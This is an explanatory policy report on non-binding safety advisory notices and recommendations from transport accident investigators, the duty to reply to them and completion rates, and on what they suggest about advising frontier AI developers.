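# Non-binding safety advisory notices for frontier AI developers, and the publication of their replies

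## What is a non-binding safety advisory notice?

A safety advisory notice is a public warning about a safety problem. An authority or accident investigator issues it and asks the companies concerned to consider the problem or act on it. The companies may ignore the advice and need not reply. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates aviation, shipping and rail accidents, has used such notices for well over a decade.

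Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether a non-binding safety advisory notice could change what they do depends partly on legal details, which are easy to confuse because official safety documents can look alike but carry very different duties. For example, an Australian airline has no duty to reply to a safety advisory notice from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), but it commits an offence if it doesn't reply to an ATSB recommendation, even though it is free to reject the recommendation.

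### The ATSB's advisory notices

According to the ATSB's *Other transport safety outputs*, the bureau aims a notice at an industry sector, an activity group, or the operators of one type of aircraft, vessel or train. Each notice has a short key message, followed by enough context for a reader who knows nothing else about the accident to understand the problem and act. The bureau puts the notice on its website, emails it to key organisations, and promotes it to the trade press and on social media.

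The ATSB can issue a notice at any time, even before an investigation ends, as its *About investigation reports* explains. On 29 April 2026 a twin-engined Diamond DA42 veered left after take-off from Parafield Airport in South Australia and hit a hangar, killing the pilot and the instructor. Investigators found a fractured rod end in the actuator that moves the nose landing gear, with early signs of fatigue cracking. Eight weeks after the accident, the ATSB's *Nose landing gear actuator detachment* (2026) warned other operators that a broken actuator could interfere with the rudder controls. The operative sentence "encourages operators of Diamond DA42 aircraft to review" the manufacturer's bulletins on the fault and to be aware of the danger. It contains no deadline or request for a reply.

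Little of the engineering in that notice was new. The manufacturer had described the hazard in service bulletins in 2013 and 2019, and the European aviation regulator had published both in airworthiness directives. The ATSB added the link to a new fatal accident. It also reported that in an earlier case the pilot had recovered full rudder control by lowering the landing gear again, which few pilots would think to do. The bureau's reading of the fracture was still preliminary. A notice suits that stage because it obliges nobody to spend money on a theory that may turn out wrong. Notices can still be slow to appear. After a power lever slid back during a King Air take-off in August 2021, the ATSB took fourteen months to issue its notice about the friction locks that hold those levers in place.

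The bureau sometimes issues a notice when it has no remedy to pass on. In January 2024, the engine of a Cessna Caravan accelerated without any command from the pilot, and the aircraft overran a short runway and flipped. The ATSB found that the flight manual had no procedure for this and that few people in the industry knew about the problem. In its notice, it therefore encouraged operators to work out their own responses for each phase of flight, write them down and train pilots in them.

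These notices all went to groups of operators, but the bureau has also written to single companies. The ATSB's *Annual report 2011–12* (2012) lists eleven notices, two of which went to Pacific National, an Australian rail freight company. Trackside monitoring had shown a growing axle-box problem on one of its wagons, and separate data showed a growing wheel-impact problem, yet the company's maintenance guidelines gave no reason to take the wagon out of service. In both notices, the ATSB advised the company to consider what the problem meant for it and to act "where considered appropriate." There are so few frontier AI developers that a notice to the whole sector would come close to naming them.

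The same annual report counted 116 safety actions in the year. Companies and other organisations took 104 of them on their own initiative, without a formal document from the bureau, which issued eleven notices and one recommendation. The bureau favoured voluntary action as a matter of policy. Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB) independently reviewed the ATSB's methods, and TSB (2014) found that both agencies prefer to persuade an organisation to fix a problem itself. They issue notices or recommendations when it has not acted or has not reduced the risk enough. A notice linked to a known safety issue can therefore be a sign that informal persuasion was not enough, although four of the eleven notices in 2011–12 were not linked to any such issue.

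### Recommendations and the duty to reply

A safety recommendation is a more formal proposal for action that the ATSB addresses to an identified organisation. The ATSB decides whether to make one based on the level of risk and how much the organisation has already done about it. The ATSB describes the safety issue without prescribing a solution, and leaves the organisation to weigh the costs and benefits of possible fixes because it considers that the organisation usually understands its own operations best.

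However, under section 25A of the *Transport Safety Investigation Act 2003*, as published by the ATSB, the organisation must reply in writing within 90 days of the report's publication. The reply must state whether the organisation accepts the recommendation, in whole or in part, and give details of any action it proposes to take if it accepts, or its reasons if it refuses. Failing to send such a reply is an offence with a maximum penalty of 30 penalty units. Australian federal law sets the value of a penalty unit and revises it from time to time.

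Section 25A creates a duty to reply, which is a legal obligation to answer advice but not to follow it. A company that refuses the advice and gives its reasons has fully complied with the section.

Even an organisation that doesn't reply is unlikely to be prosecuted. The ATSB's *Failure to respond to a Safety Recommendation* describes a graduated approach in which the bureau normally keeps talking to the organisation. It refers a case to the federal police only if the failure to respond was deliberate or reckless, the safety stakes are serious enough, and a police investigation seems necessary to obtain compliance or deter others. A less serious safety matter can still qualify if the bureau has no other way to make the organisation explain to the industry and the public how it is dealing with the problem, which suggests that the duty is meant to secure that explanation. The bureau also publishes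 failures to respond, which may worry a large company more than the fine does.

Section 25A covers only recommendations, so it creates no duty to answer an advisory notice. A company's response can still be public, because the ATSB maintains a searchable register of safety issues that lists each issue's owner, the owner's response and the current status. One entry concerns Damoda, whose drone-show control software displayed the wind speed but did not alert the pilot when it passed the limit. A response register is a public list like this one, which shows official advice alongside the addressee's reply and the state of progress.

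### The British version

The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) attaches a similar duty to its recommendations and also grades the responses. The AAIB's *What is a Safety Recommendation?* (2018) states explicitly that the addressee has no obligation to act. The addressee must still respond within 90 days of receiving the recommendation, whereas the Australian deadline runs from publication. The response must set out the planned actions and their timing, or the reasons for taking no action.

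The AAIB then has 60 days to assess the response. An "adequate" response fully meets the intent of the recommendation, and the AAIB expects the action to deal with the safety issue. A "partially adequate" response goes some way towards this, but more action is needed. A "not adequate" response addresses neither the intent nor the issue. For either of the lower grades, the AAIB writes to the addressee with its reasons and may ask it to reconsider. It publishes the recommendation, the response and its assessment together.

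The AAIB assesses only the response, so an airline can earn an "adequate" for a good plan that it has not yet carried out. Counting "closed" recommendations as solved problems would overstate how much changed. For recommendations from before 2019, "closed" may mean only that the AAIB expects to hear nothing more, and some of those addressees had made clear that they would not act. For later ones, it means that the addressee has completed its planned actions, or that it planned none and received a "not adequate".

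Canada's approach is in between. When the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) compared its system with Australia's in 2014, it tracked responses to its safety advisory letters, which are similar to the Australian notices, but assessed only the responses to its recommendations.

### Investigators and regulators

The ATSB and the AAIB are investigators, not regulators. An investigator works out why something went wrong and tells others what might stop it from happening again. A regulator writes or applies rules for an industry and has powers of enforcement, meaning it can legally compel information or action, or punish, by order, recall, fine or prosecution. New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) makes recommendations to the transport regulators because, according to its *Recommendations reporting*, they are in the strongest position to influence operators,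 since they can compel as well as educate and persuade.

Australia's *Transport Safety Investigation Act 2003* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2003) has a whole part on investigation powers and makes it an offence to hinder an investigation. Investigators can use these powers to establish what happened, but not to order an airline to change its aircraft.

In return for candour, investigators offer a no-blame investigation, which examines causes without assigning legal fault or liability. The ATSB names most of the organisations involved in an accident but states that naming them implies nothing adverse, and it does not name individuals in its final reports. Under section 27 of the Act, its reports are not admissible in evidence. Section 26, as the ATSB reproduces it, also protects drafts sent out for comment. Nobody can make a recipient disclose a draft to a court, and an employer may not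 discipline staff on the basis of a draft. Limited-use protection is a narrower safeguard that bars regulators from using information a company gave to one authority to penalise that company.

Circulating drafts resembles coordinated disclosure in software security, where researchers tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period. In both cases, the company can start on a fix before the public knows about the problem.

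Keeping the two roles apart is difficult in practice. In November 2009 a medical flight operated by the Australian company Pel-Air ran low on fuel, could not land at Norfolk Island in bad weather, and ditched in the sea. All six people aboard survived. The ATSB and the aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), opened parallel inquiries, and CASA made clear that it intended to take regulatory action against the pilot. According to the TSB, the ATSB's lead investigator came to believe that the investigation should avoid the issues CASA was covering, while the bureau's managers thought it was fully independent. Because nobody cleared up the misunderstanding, the bureau conducted only two interviews with managers and pilots at the airline. The Australian Senate later referred the affair to a committee. Its terms of reference, as given in the Department of Infrastructure's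 *Committee Report into Aviation Accident Investigations* (2014), included communications between agencies during an investigation.

The distinction matters for AI because some of the public bodies closest to the developers are not regulators either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test AI models but do not regulate them. In that respect they resemble the ATSB more than CASA, though unlike the ATSB they do not investigate accidents under a no-blame statute.

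### From notice to order

Two further instruments compel companies to hand over information, but only an order compels them to change what they do. Mandatory incident reporting legally requires a company to tell an authority about defined incidents within a set time. Australian transport law, for example, requires an immediate report and then a written one within 72 hours. A binding information request requires a company to answer particular questions or produce particular documents.

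| Instrument | Who speaks to whom | What the recipient or company must answer | What it must do about the hazard | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advisory notice | Investigator or other authority to a sector, a group of operators or one company | Nothing | Nothing | The notice, and a reply if there is one and someone publishes it |
| Safety recommendation with a duty to reply | Investigator to an identified organisation | Whether it accepts, what it plans, or why it refuses; 90 days in Australia and the UK | Nothing | The recommendation and the reply; in the UK also the investigator's grade |
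| Mandatory incident report | Company to authority | The facts of a defined incident, by a deadline | Nothing under the reporting duty itself | Often only summaries or de-identified data |
| Binding information request | Investigator or regulator to a company | The questions or documents in the request | Nothing | Usually nothing at the time; later findings may draw on the material |
| Order | Regulator to one company or to everyone who operates a product | Whatever the order specifies | Carry out the measure or an approved alternative | Usually the order itself |

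The mandatory report is the only one of the five that the company initiates. An authority can issue a notice only about a problem it knows of, and in transport, reports from operators are one of the main ways it learns of problems.

A single hazard can prompt several of these instruments. On the Cessna 206, a six-seat light aircraft, the extended wing flaps block part of the rear cargo door, which is also the emergency exit for the back seats. After a fatal accident in 2018, Transport Canada issued a directive, legally binding since 2020, that required operators carrying passengers in the back row to remove a middle seat or fit an approved modification. In 2021 Australia's regulator, CASA, recommended that operators consider the Canadian changes but did not require them. In September 2024 the pilot of a Cessna 206 in Western Australia abandoned a landing after two bounces, but the aircraft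 failed to climb and hit the ground with its flaps extended. An older passenger and a child in the back row could not get out through the cargo door and had to climb over the middle seats to escape. In June 2025 the ATSB issued a notice that "strongly encourages" owners and operators to review the Canadian directive and consider removing a seat or fitting one of the modifications, though Australian operators could still decline.

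## Why would a company act on advice it is free to ignore?

A company that ignores a safety advisory notice breaks no law, so it would act on one only out of self-interest or a sense of responsibility. This could happen in four main ways. The company may learn something from the notice. Customers, staff, insurers and investors may read it too. Lawyers may later use it to prove the company knew about a risk. The company may also take it as a sign that regulation is coming.

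### Learning about the problem

Sometimes a company acts because it learns of a problem it didn't know about and wants to fix it. Operators of the Cessna Caravan had no procedure for an engine that accelerated on its own, and they had good reason to want one. Such a notice would work even if only the recipient read it.

Frontier AI developers are probably less likely than other companies to learn of a problem from a notice, because they train and test their own models and usually know more about them than any authority does. But an authority might know about an incident at a competitor, or have found the same weakness in several companies' models.

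A notice can also help people inside the company who already know about the problem. In his fieldwork on coal mines, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite saw safety managers take inspectors aside and show them hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix. The managers expected head office to pay if an inspector insisted. An AI developer's safety staff could use a public notice in much the same way, although the notice wouldn't oblige the company to act.

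### Other people reading the notice

Business customers might ask a developer what it has done about a published warning, and an insurer might ask before renewing a policy. Staff may not want to work for a company that ignored the warning. Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite interviewed executives of large companies that had been through publicity crises over alleged wrongdoing. Serious financial damage was not widespread, but the executives cared deeply about their own reputations and their company's. So publicity might influence a company even if it has little effect on sales.

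### Proof that the company knew

In a negligence case, a court generally asks whether the defendant took reasonable care against a risk it could foresee. A company that received a dated official warning will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger.

A recent American case against Tesla shows how much a company's knowledge can matter, although the claims that went to trial were for defective design and failure to warn. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, reached for it, and drove through an intersection into a parked car, pushing it into two pedestrians. Naibel Benavides Leon was killed and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*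 (2025), McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he owned the car. Tesla had recorded his misuse of Autopilot but had not significantly restricted his access to it.

The plaintiffs also wanted to show the jury what Tesla knew about other crashes. According to *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), a case summary by the legal research service midpage, the judge admitted 211 accident reports from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, but only to show that Tesla had notice of a dangerous defect. For that purpose, the other crashes did not have to resemble McGee's as closely as courts usually require. The judge excluded every part of the reports by the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent accident investigator, because federal law bars their use in civil suits.

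The jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reported that Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, and that an appeal could still reduce or overturn the award. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) explained that punitive damages required clear and convincing evidence of gross negligence or intentional misconduct, and that intentional misconduct meant Tesla actually knew its conduct was wrong and likely to injure someone. Evidence of what Tesla knew was therefore relevant to the punitive damages, which made up most of the award, though nobody outside the jury can say how much the 211 reports contributed.

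Australian law also keeps the reports of its transport safety investigator, the ATSB, out of evidence. If a similar rule covered notices to AI developers, a jury might never see the notices, although it might still see a company's internal emails about them. A notice from a regulator could therefore carry more legal weight than the same text from an investigator.

Legal risk can also discourage a company from looking for problems. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of disclosure, gives the example of a drug company that might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish all the results. A notice makes it harder for a company to remain ignorant of one particular hazard.

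### The prospect of regulation

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, makes the best-known argument that persuasion works better with sanctions behind it. They proposed that a regulator begin with persuasion and escalate only if the company doesn't cooperate. It would send a warning letter, then impose civil penalties, then prosecute, and finally suspend or revoke the company's licence. If the company started to cooperate, the regulator would ease off.

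They argued that starting with punishment wastes money and alienates managers who already want to do the right thing, while relying only on persuasion lets less scrupulous companies take advantage. A regulator that can escalate gets the benefits of persuasion and is harder to exploit. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite called such regulators "Benign Big Guns", which can use a soft approach because they have severe sanctions and a range of milder ones available.

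Ayres and Braithwaite applied the same idea to whole industries. A government would first let an industry regulate itself, then move towards direct rules and compulsory punishment if that failed. Safety advisory notices to AI developers would belong at the gentle end of this scale. Developers would have more reason to act on the notices if they expected legislators to respond to inaction with binding rules.

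The evidence in *Responsive Regulation* was only suggestive. A study of 96 Australian regulators had found that one group had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or closing broadcasters, but hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether these regulators achieved their goals better than the others. On his website, Braithwaite lists later studies that he considers evidence that the approach is effective, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime.

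Other scholars are less convinced. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, drew on fifty interviews at the UK's environment department and made several criticisms that bear on AI:

- A regulator may not have time to escalate step by step when the risk is potentially catastrophic.
- Competition, or the culture of an industry, often influences a company much more than its regulator does.
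- Some sanctions are so severe that nobody believes the regulator will use them. Baldwin and Black mention revoking a major utility's licence. Withdrawing a widely used AI model might be similar.
- Companies may receive confusing messages when several authorities share responsibility. Advice to an AI developer might come from a testing institute with no sanctions of its own, while a separate regulator decides whether to escalate.

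Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, points out that gradual escalation has also been hard to carry out. So a developer might reasonably doubt that ignoring a notice would lead to anything worse. Competition seems the most serious of these problems for frontier AI, because a fix that delays a model gives rivals time to get ahead.

### A simple decision rule

These considerations fit into one rough rule. A company acts on a notice if

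C < B + (p × R) + L

C is the cost of the fix, and B is the company's own benefit from it, such as fewer failures later. The chance that others notice inaction is p, and R is the reputational loss if they do. L is the expected legal cost of doing nothing, including lawsuits and any stricter rules that inaction makes more likely.

A notice could increase several of these terms. The company might raise its estimate of B when it learns about the problem. Publication increases p, and a record that the company knew about the risk increases L.

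Suppose an authority finds that users can easily get around a filter on dangerous requests, and the developer could repair the filter with a few weeks of engineering. Then suppose the authority finds a deeper fault, which the developer can fix only by retraining part of a major new model and launching it six weeks late. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Invented figures, in $ million | Filter repair, private warning | Filter repair, published notice | Six-week delay, private warning | Six-week delay, published notice |
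|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fix (C) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 120 | 120 |
| Company's own benefit (B) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that others notice inaction (p) | 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Reputational loss if they do (R) | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected reputational loss (p × R) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Expected legal cost (L) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 | 5 |
| Total reason to act | 0.35 | 0.85 | 11.5 | 20 |
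| Does the company act? | No | Yes | No | No |

Publication gives the company enough reason to repair the filter, but not nearly enough to accept the delay. Even if everyone were certain to notice the company's inaction, the total in the last column would rise only to $115 million, which is less than the delay would cost.

With these numbers, publication changes the decision about the filter only if the repair costs between $350,000 and $850,000. The company would make a cheaper repair after a private warning, and it would refuse a more expensive one even if the notice were published. A high rate of compliance with published notices can therefore overstate the effect of publication, since companies might have made many of the same fixes after a private warning.

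The rule leaves out most of the harm to the public. If the deeper fault could cause a billion dollars of damage to other people, this company counts that damage only to the extent that it affects its reputation or legal costs. Those legal costs may be small even for serious faults, because lawsuits are uncertain. Fortune (2025) reported before the Florida trial that suits against Tesla over crashes were often dismissed or settled.

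Real companies are less calculating than this. Braithwaite found that profit-making nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Some managers said they agreed because it was the law, and others because they shared the inspector's view of what was best for residents. A developer whose leaders worry about the same risk as the authority might accept a delay that it should refuse under the rule. But relying on this would be unwise when the cost is very large.

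### Why would a company reply?

A company decides separately whether to reply to a notice and whether to act on it. It might fix the problem without replying, or reply at length and change very little. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of what economists call the unravelling argument, which suggests that a duty to reply may be unnecessary.

Suppose five developers receive the same notice, and each knows how well it has dealt with the problem on a scale from 1 (it has done nothing) to 5 (it has fixed it completely). Each score belongs to one developer, but readers don't know which. If nobody replies, readers give every developer the average score of 3. The developers with a 4 and a 5 can do better by publishing proof of what they did. The remaining three now have an average of 2, so the developer with a 3 replies as well. That leaves an average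 of 1.5, so the developer with a 2 replies too. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, and readers can infer from its silence that it has done nothing.

The argument depends on strong assumptions, which Dranove and Jin set out in their review. Companies must know their own quality and be able to prove it to readers at no cost. Quality must be measurable on a single scale that everybody understands, and readers must all value improvements in the same way. Readers must also know how quality varies across the industry and draw the right conclusion from a company's silence. Finally, companies must not consider how their disclosures would affect competition between them.

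Several of these assumptions look doubtful for AI developers. A silent developer may have refused to act, but it may also be unaffected or not yet know whether it is affected. *Certification Design with Common Values* describes a 1985 result by Ronald Dye that if some sellers don't know the quality of their own goods, sellers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them. Similarly, an AI developer that has found a serious problem could stay silent and be mistaken for one that is still investigating.

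Replying also carries risks. A written reply could become evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers may advise a company to say nothing even if it has fixed the problem. Legal protection for replies might reduce this risk. A company may also worry that replying once will make later silence look worse. When disclosure can hurt a company, only companies with sufficiently good news have a reason to disclose. Readers then can't tell whether a silent company had a mediocre answer or a bad one.

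Because there are few frontier developers, they may also prefer not to draw attention to a hazard that their models share. Dranove and Jin describe how cigarette manufacturers avoided discussing long-term harm, even if their own cigarettes were less harmful than others, because the subject could reduce demand for all of them. And a reply such as "we take this seriously and have made improvements" proves very little, because outsiders often can't check it.

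Even without these problems, readers might not be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this in a laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was closer to the secret number. Under the unravelling argument, the second player should always guess 1 after silence.

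When a number was withheld, many players guessed far above the average withheld number. The players with the secret numbers could therefore profit from silence, and they revealed less than the theory predicts. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), the version published six years later, reports that the players who withheld bad numbers had, on average, accurate beliefs about how others would guess. An AI developer could similarly learn that silence does it little harm.

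Jin and colleagues also tried to make the guessers more sceptical. Telling them the average of the numbers that players had revealed made no difference. But their guesses improved when they learned how often players revealed each number, because they could see that silence usually meant a low number. For safety notices, this suggests publishing how often companies replied when they had fixed the problem and when they hadn't. An authority could do that only if it later found out what the silent companies had done.

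Publishing notices and replies puts pressure on a company only if people read them. A specialist notice about an AI model may get little attention outside the companies concerned, and people who have never heard of it won't know that a reply is missing.

### What these arguments predict

Records of how companies responded to past notices, in AI or in other industries, could test these arguments. If they are right:

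- Companies should make cheap fixes much more often than expensive ones. Publication should make the most difference to fixes that are slightly too expensive for a company to make after a private warning.
- Notices that contain new information should lead to action even when few people read them. Notices about problems the company already knew about should depend more on publicity or on the threat of regulation.
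- Companies should follow advice more often when a regulator has a credible power to act on the same problem, and less often when that threat recedes.
- Companies that have fixed a problem should reply more often than those that haven't. The difference should be greater when the notice names the company and readers can see that it hasn't replied.
- If fear of lawsuits keeps companies silent, legal protection should produce more replies from companies that had already fixed the problem, even if it doesn't lead to any more fixes.

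## How often is non-binding safety advice followed, with and without a duty to reply?

Organisations eventually follow most formal safety recommendations, at least according to the investigators who make them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has issued more than 15,700 since 1967. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, recipients carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 the agency has closed. The ATSB's annual report gives no comparable figure for safety advisory notices, so it is much harder to say how often organisations follow advice they don't have to answer.

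### The headline figures

The table compares four long-running schemes whose recommendations are not binding. One of them, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), investigates industrial chemical accidents.

| Scheme | Issued | Share answered | Share accepted | Share completed | Who judges completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB recommendations | More than 15,700 since 1967; 131 in 2025 | No headline figure | No headline figure | 82% of closed recommendations | The board, by vote |
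| CSB recommendations | 1,061 | No headline figure | No headline figure | 88% closed, for any reason | The board, by vote |
| ATSB recommendations | 19 in 2024–25 | No headline figure | No headline figure | No separate figure; 63% of all safety issues found that year | The ATSB |
| AAIB recommendations | 9 in 2025 | Published case by case | Published case by case | Published case by case | The AAIB |
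| ATSB safety advisory notices | 7 in 2024–25 | No figure | No figure | No figure | Nobody, publicly |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't show which scheme works best. The NTSB's 82% excludes recommendations that are still open. Recipients have carried out roughly two-thirds of all recommendations the board has issued, although some of the open ones are recent and may still be carried out.

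In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90%. Many of the closed recommendations were issued in earlier years. The board also counts closures separately for each organisation, but counts a new recommendation once even if it goes to several. The 113 acceptable closures therefore shouldn't be divided by the 131 recommendations issued in 2025, which become 302 when counted by recipient.

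The CSB's 88% needs even more care, because a recommendation can be closed without having been followed. A count on the CSB's website shows 932 closed and 129 open but doesn't break them down by outcome, so individual decisions are more informative. Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Updated the Status of 6 Investigation Recommendations* (2026) reported that on 13 May 2026 the board closed one recommendation because the recipient had taken acceptable action, one because it had done more than the board asked, and one because it had found an acceptable alternative. At that point 116 of 1,035 recommendations were open, and by the time of the website's count the board had issued 26 more and closed 13.

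The ATSB reports on safety issues, which include problems that organisations fixed without a recommendation. The ATSB's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) gives these figures:

| Year in which the ATSB identified the issue | Safety issues | Share addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 88 | 63% |
| 2023–24 | 69 | 86% |
| 2022–23 | 57 | 90% |
| 2021–22 | 56 | 90% |

Organisations have addressed a larger share of the older issues, up to about 90%. The mix of issues in each year may explain some of the difference, but the pattern suggests that a count taken in the first year would miss a lot of later action. The ATSB expects the 2024–25 figure to rise because large changes take time.

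The AAIB makes so few recommendations that the percentage followed in a single year would mean little. It made 20 in 2024, according to its *Annual Safety Review 2024*, and nine in 2025. Industry also took 97 safety actions in 2025 as a result of AAIB investigations, without a recommendation, according to the AAIB's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2026).

### Who decides that advice has been followed?

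In all four schemes, the body that gave the advice decides whether the recipient followed it. At the CSB, staff evaluate the recipient's replies and the board votes on the recommendation's status, as the CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* explains. The investigators know the problem well, but they have a reason to be generous, since a high completion rate makes them look effective. The ATSB uses the share of safety issues addressed as a performance measure, with targets of 65% for the latest year and 85% for the year before.

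The ATSB also gives half credit when an organisation has only partly dealt with an issue, which it did not do in its earlier annual reports. It usually has to judge a fix before anyone knows how well it works. After a bulk carrier ran aground at Port Hedland, the port authority adopted better towing practices, and the ATSB closed the issue because the change "should adequately address" it. That was a reasonable prediction, but nobody had yet observed fewer accidents.

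The AAIB usefully records its opinion of a reply separately from the progress of the work. One recommendation, from its investigation of an accident to the aircraft G-BXBU, led the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) to plan a rule change. The CAA then said that a shortage of resources would probably delay publication until 2027 or 2028. In July 2026 the AAIB's public record still listed the reply as "adequate" but the action as ongoing, with another update due on 30 November 2026.

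Sometimes the completed action is just more advice. The NTSB asked the US pipeline regulator to issue a bulletin encouraging pipeline companies to adopt safety management systems, which are organised methods for finding and controlling risks. The regulator did so in March 2025, and the NTSB lists this among its adopted recommendations, but the bulletin doesn't oblige any company to adopt such a system. Similarly, once the CAA had published a leaflet for pilots who declare their own medical fitness, the AAIB closed a recommendation about them. Both recipients did what they said they would do, but that doesn't show whether pipeline companies or pilots changed their behaviour.

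The same could happen with AI. An authority might advise a developer to publish guidance for its business customers on using a model safely, and the developer might do it within a week. The authority could truthfully report that the developer had followed its advice, even if no customer read the guidance.

### Why a high rate can still mean a small effect

Even an honestly reported completion rate would not show how much the advice changed what organisations did. Measuring that would require knowing what they would have done without it.

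A case involving Coulson Aviation, an American aerial firefighting company, shows the problem. One of its Boeing 737s crashed in Western Australia in February 2023. In November 2024 the ATSB recommended that the company change how the second pilot warns the first during low-level drops of fire retardant. Coulson replied that it had developed standard callouts earlier that year and introduced them in its spring training. The ATSB closed the recommendation in January 2025. The accident, or contact with investigators, may well have prompted the change, but the published recommendation could not have, because it came out months after the change.

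The NTSB's count of safety actions also can't measure its influence. The board defines these as improvements that organisations make without a formal recommendation, including changes made independently of its investigations. It counted 356 in 2025. Some clearly followed a conversation with investigators. When a Boston streetcar derailed in October 2024, the NTSB couldn't work out why the driver had gone through a double-red signal, because the streetcar had no cameras. Investigators stressed the value of cameras to the transit authority, which began fitting them to all its streetcars in April 2025.

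Investigators also choose what to recommend, so their success rate will be high if they mostly ask for things that organisations are willing to do. The example below uses invented numbers, chosen to match the 82% rate that the NTSB reports.

| Invented figures | Cheap fixes | Expensive fixes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Fixes that would have happened anyway | 60 | 2 | 62 |
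| Fixes that happened after the recommendation | 76 | 6 | 82 |
| Fixes that the recommendations added | 16 | 4 | 20 |

Recipients carry out 82 of every 100 recommendations, but only 20 of those 82 fixes happen because of the recommendation. If the investigator stopped recommending expensive fixes, the share carried out would rise from 82% to 95%, but four useful fixes would be lost. An authority that wanted a good record with AI developers would also be tempted to leave out expensive recommendations.

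Selection can also lower completion rates. When the TSB reviewed the ATSB's methods, it found that investigators tend to make a formal recommendation only when persuasion hasn't been enough. In 2024–25 the ATSB counted 65 safety actions that organisations took on their own initiative, compared with 19 recommendations. Many of the easiest fixes never become recommendations, so a recommendation may be more influential than its completion rate suggests.

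Closure rates can hide long disagreements, because an investigator can keep a refusal out of its closure rate for years by continuing to argue. At the end of 2025, the US Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 open NTSB recommendations with replies that the board considered unacceptable, including 60 at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and 62 at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. As a whole, the group accounted for only seven of the year's unacceptable closures.

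### What do organisations refuse?

If cost matters as much as the decision rule for companies suggests, we would expect organisations to refuse advice more often when it is expensive to follow. None of the four schemes publishes the cost of each recommendation, so this can't be calculated properly, but the individual cases mostly fit the pattern.

Queensland Rail's trains have a warning system that makes the same sound for a red signal as for other restrictive signals, so drivers can get used to it and miss a red. To fix this, railways would have had to modify the technology widely. Queensland Rail took other steps to stop trains passing red signals, and the ATSB closed the issue as not addressed, citing the "substantial difficulty" of changing the system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets global aviation standards, declined to make centreline lights compulsory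 on certain wide runways, partly because of doubts about costs and benefits. An ICAO working group also thought a requirement to fit flight recorders to all small passenger aircraft was unlikely to be achieved, and members were concerned about the expense.

Cheaper changes to procedures and training resolved many of the issues that the ATSB lists as resolved. For example, after locomotives collided with a grain train in New South Wales, the rail company Southern Shorthaul Railroad rewrote its work instructions and training materials on couplings, and the ATSB considered the issue fixed.

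Recipients sometimes make expensive changes, but slowly. In May 2019 the ATSB recommended that Darwin's airport deal with the poor visual cues on its 60-metre-wide runway, where a Boeing 737 had veered off at night. The airport reported in March 2025, almost six years later, that it had finished installing new edge and approach lighting.

This suggests there is a reasonable chance that AI developers would follow a notice asking for a new filter or a clearer warning. A notice asking a company to delay or withdraw a major model seems more like the advice on runway lights or flight recorders, and it would be useless if the company took six years to act on it.

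### The Washington collision

The NTSB's work on the worst recent American air accident met with both quick action and long resistance. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operating as American Airlines flight 5342 collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft.

Investigators found that helicopters on a route near the airport did not have enough separation from aircraft landing on runway 33 or taking off from runway 15, the same strip used in the opposite direction. On 7 March, less than six weeks after the accident and long before the investigation ended, the NTSB made two urgent recommendations to the FAA. It uses the "urgent" label only for advice that needs immediate action to prevent similar deaths. According to the NTSB, the Transportation Secretary acted immediately.

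The NTSB had much less success with collision-warning equipment. Since January 2020, aircraft in most controlled US airspace have had to broadcast their position using a system called ADS-B Out. A separate system, ADS-B In, receives these broadcasts and can show pilots nearby traffic and warn them when another aircraft is too close. The FAA doesn't require ADS-B In, although the board had pressed for it before.

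According to a simulation described in NTSB (2026), the airline's pilots would have heard a first warning from such a system 59 seconds before the collision, giving the helicopter's direction and distance, and a second 35 seconds before. In its final set of 50 recommendations, the board asked the FAA to require ADS-B In, with audible alerts, on all aircraft flying where ADS-B Out is already compulsory. It asked the Pentagon to do the same for military aircraft.

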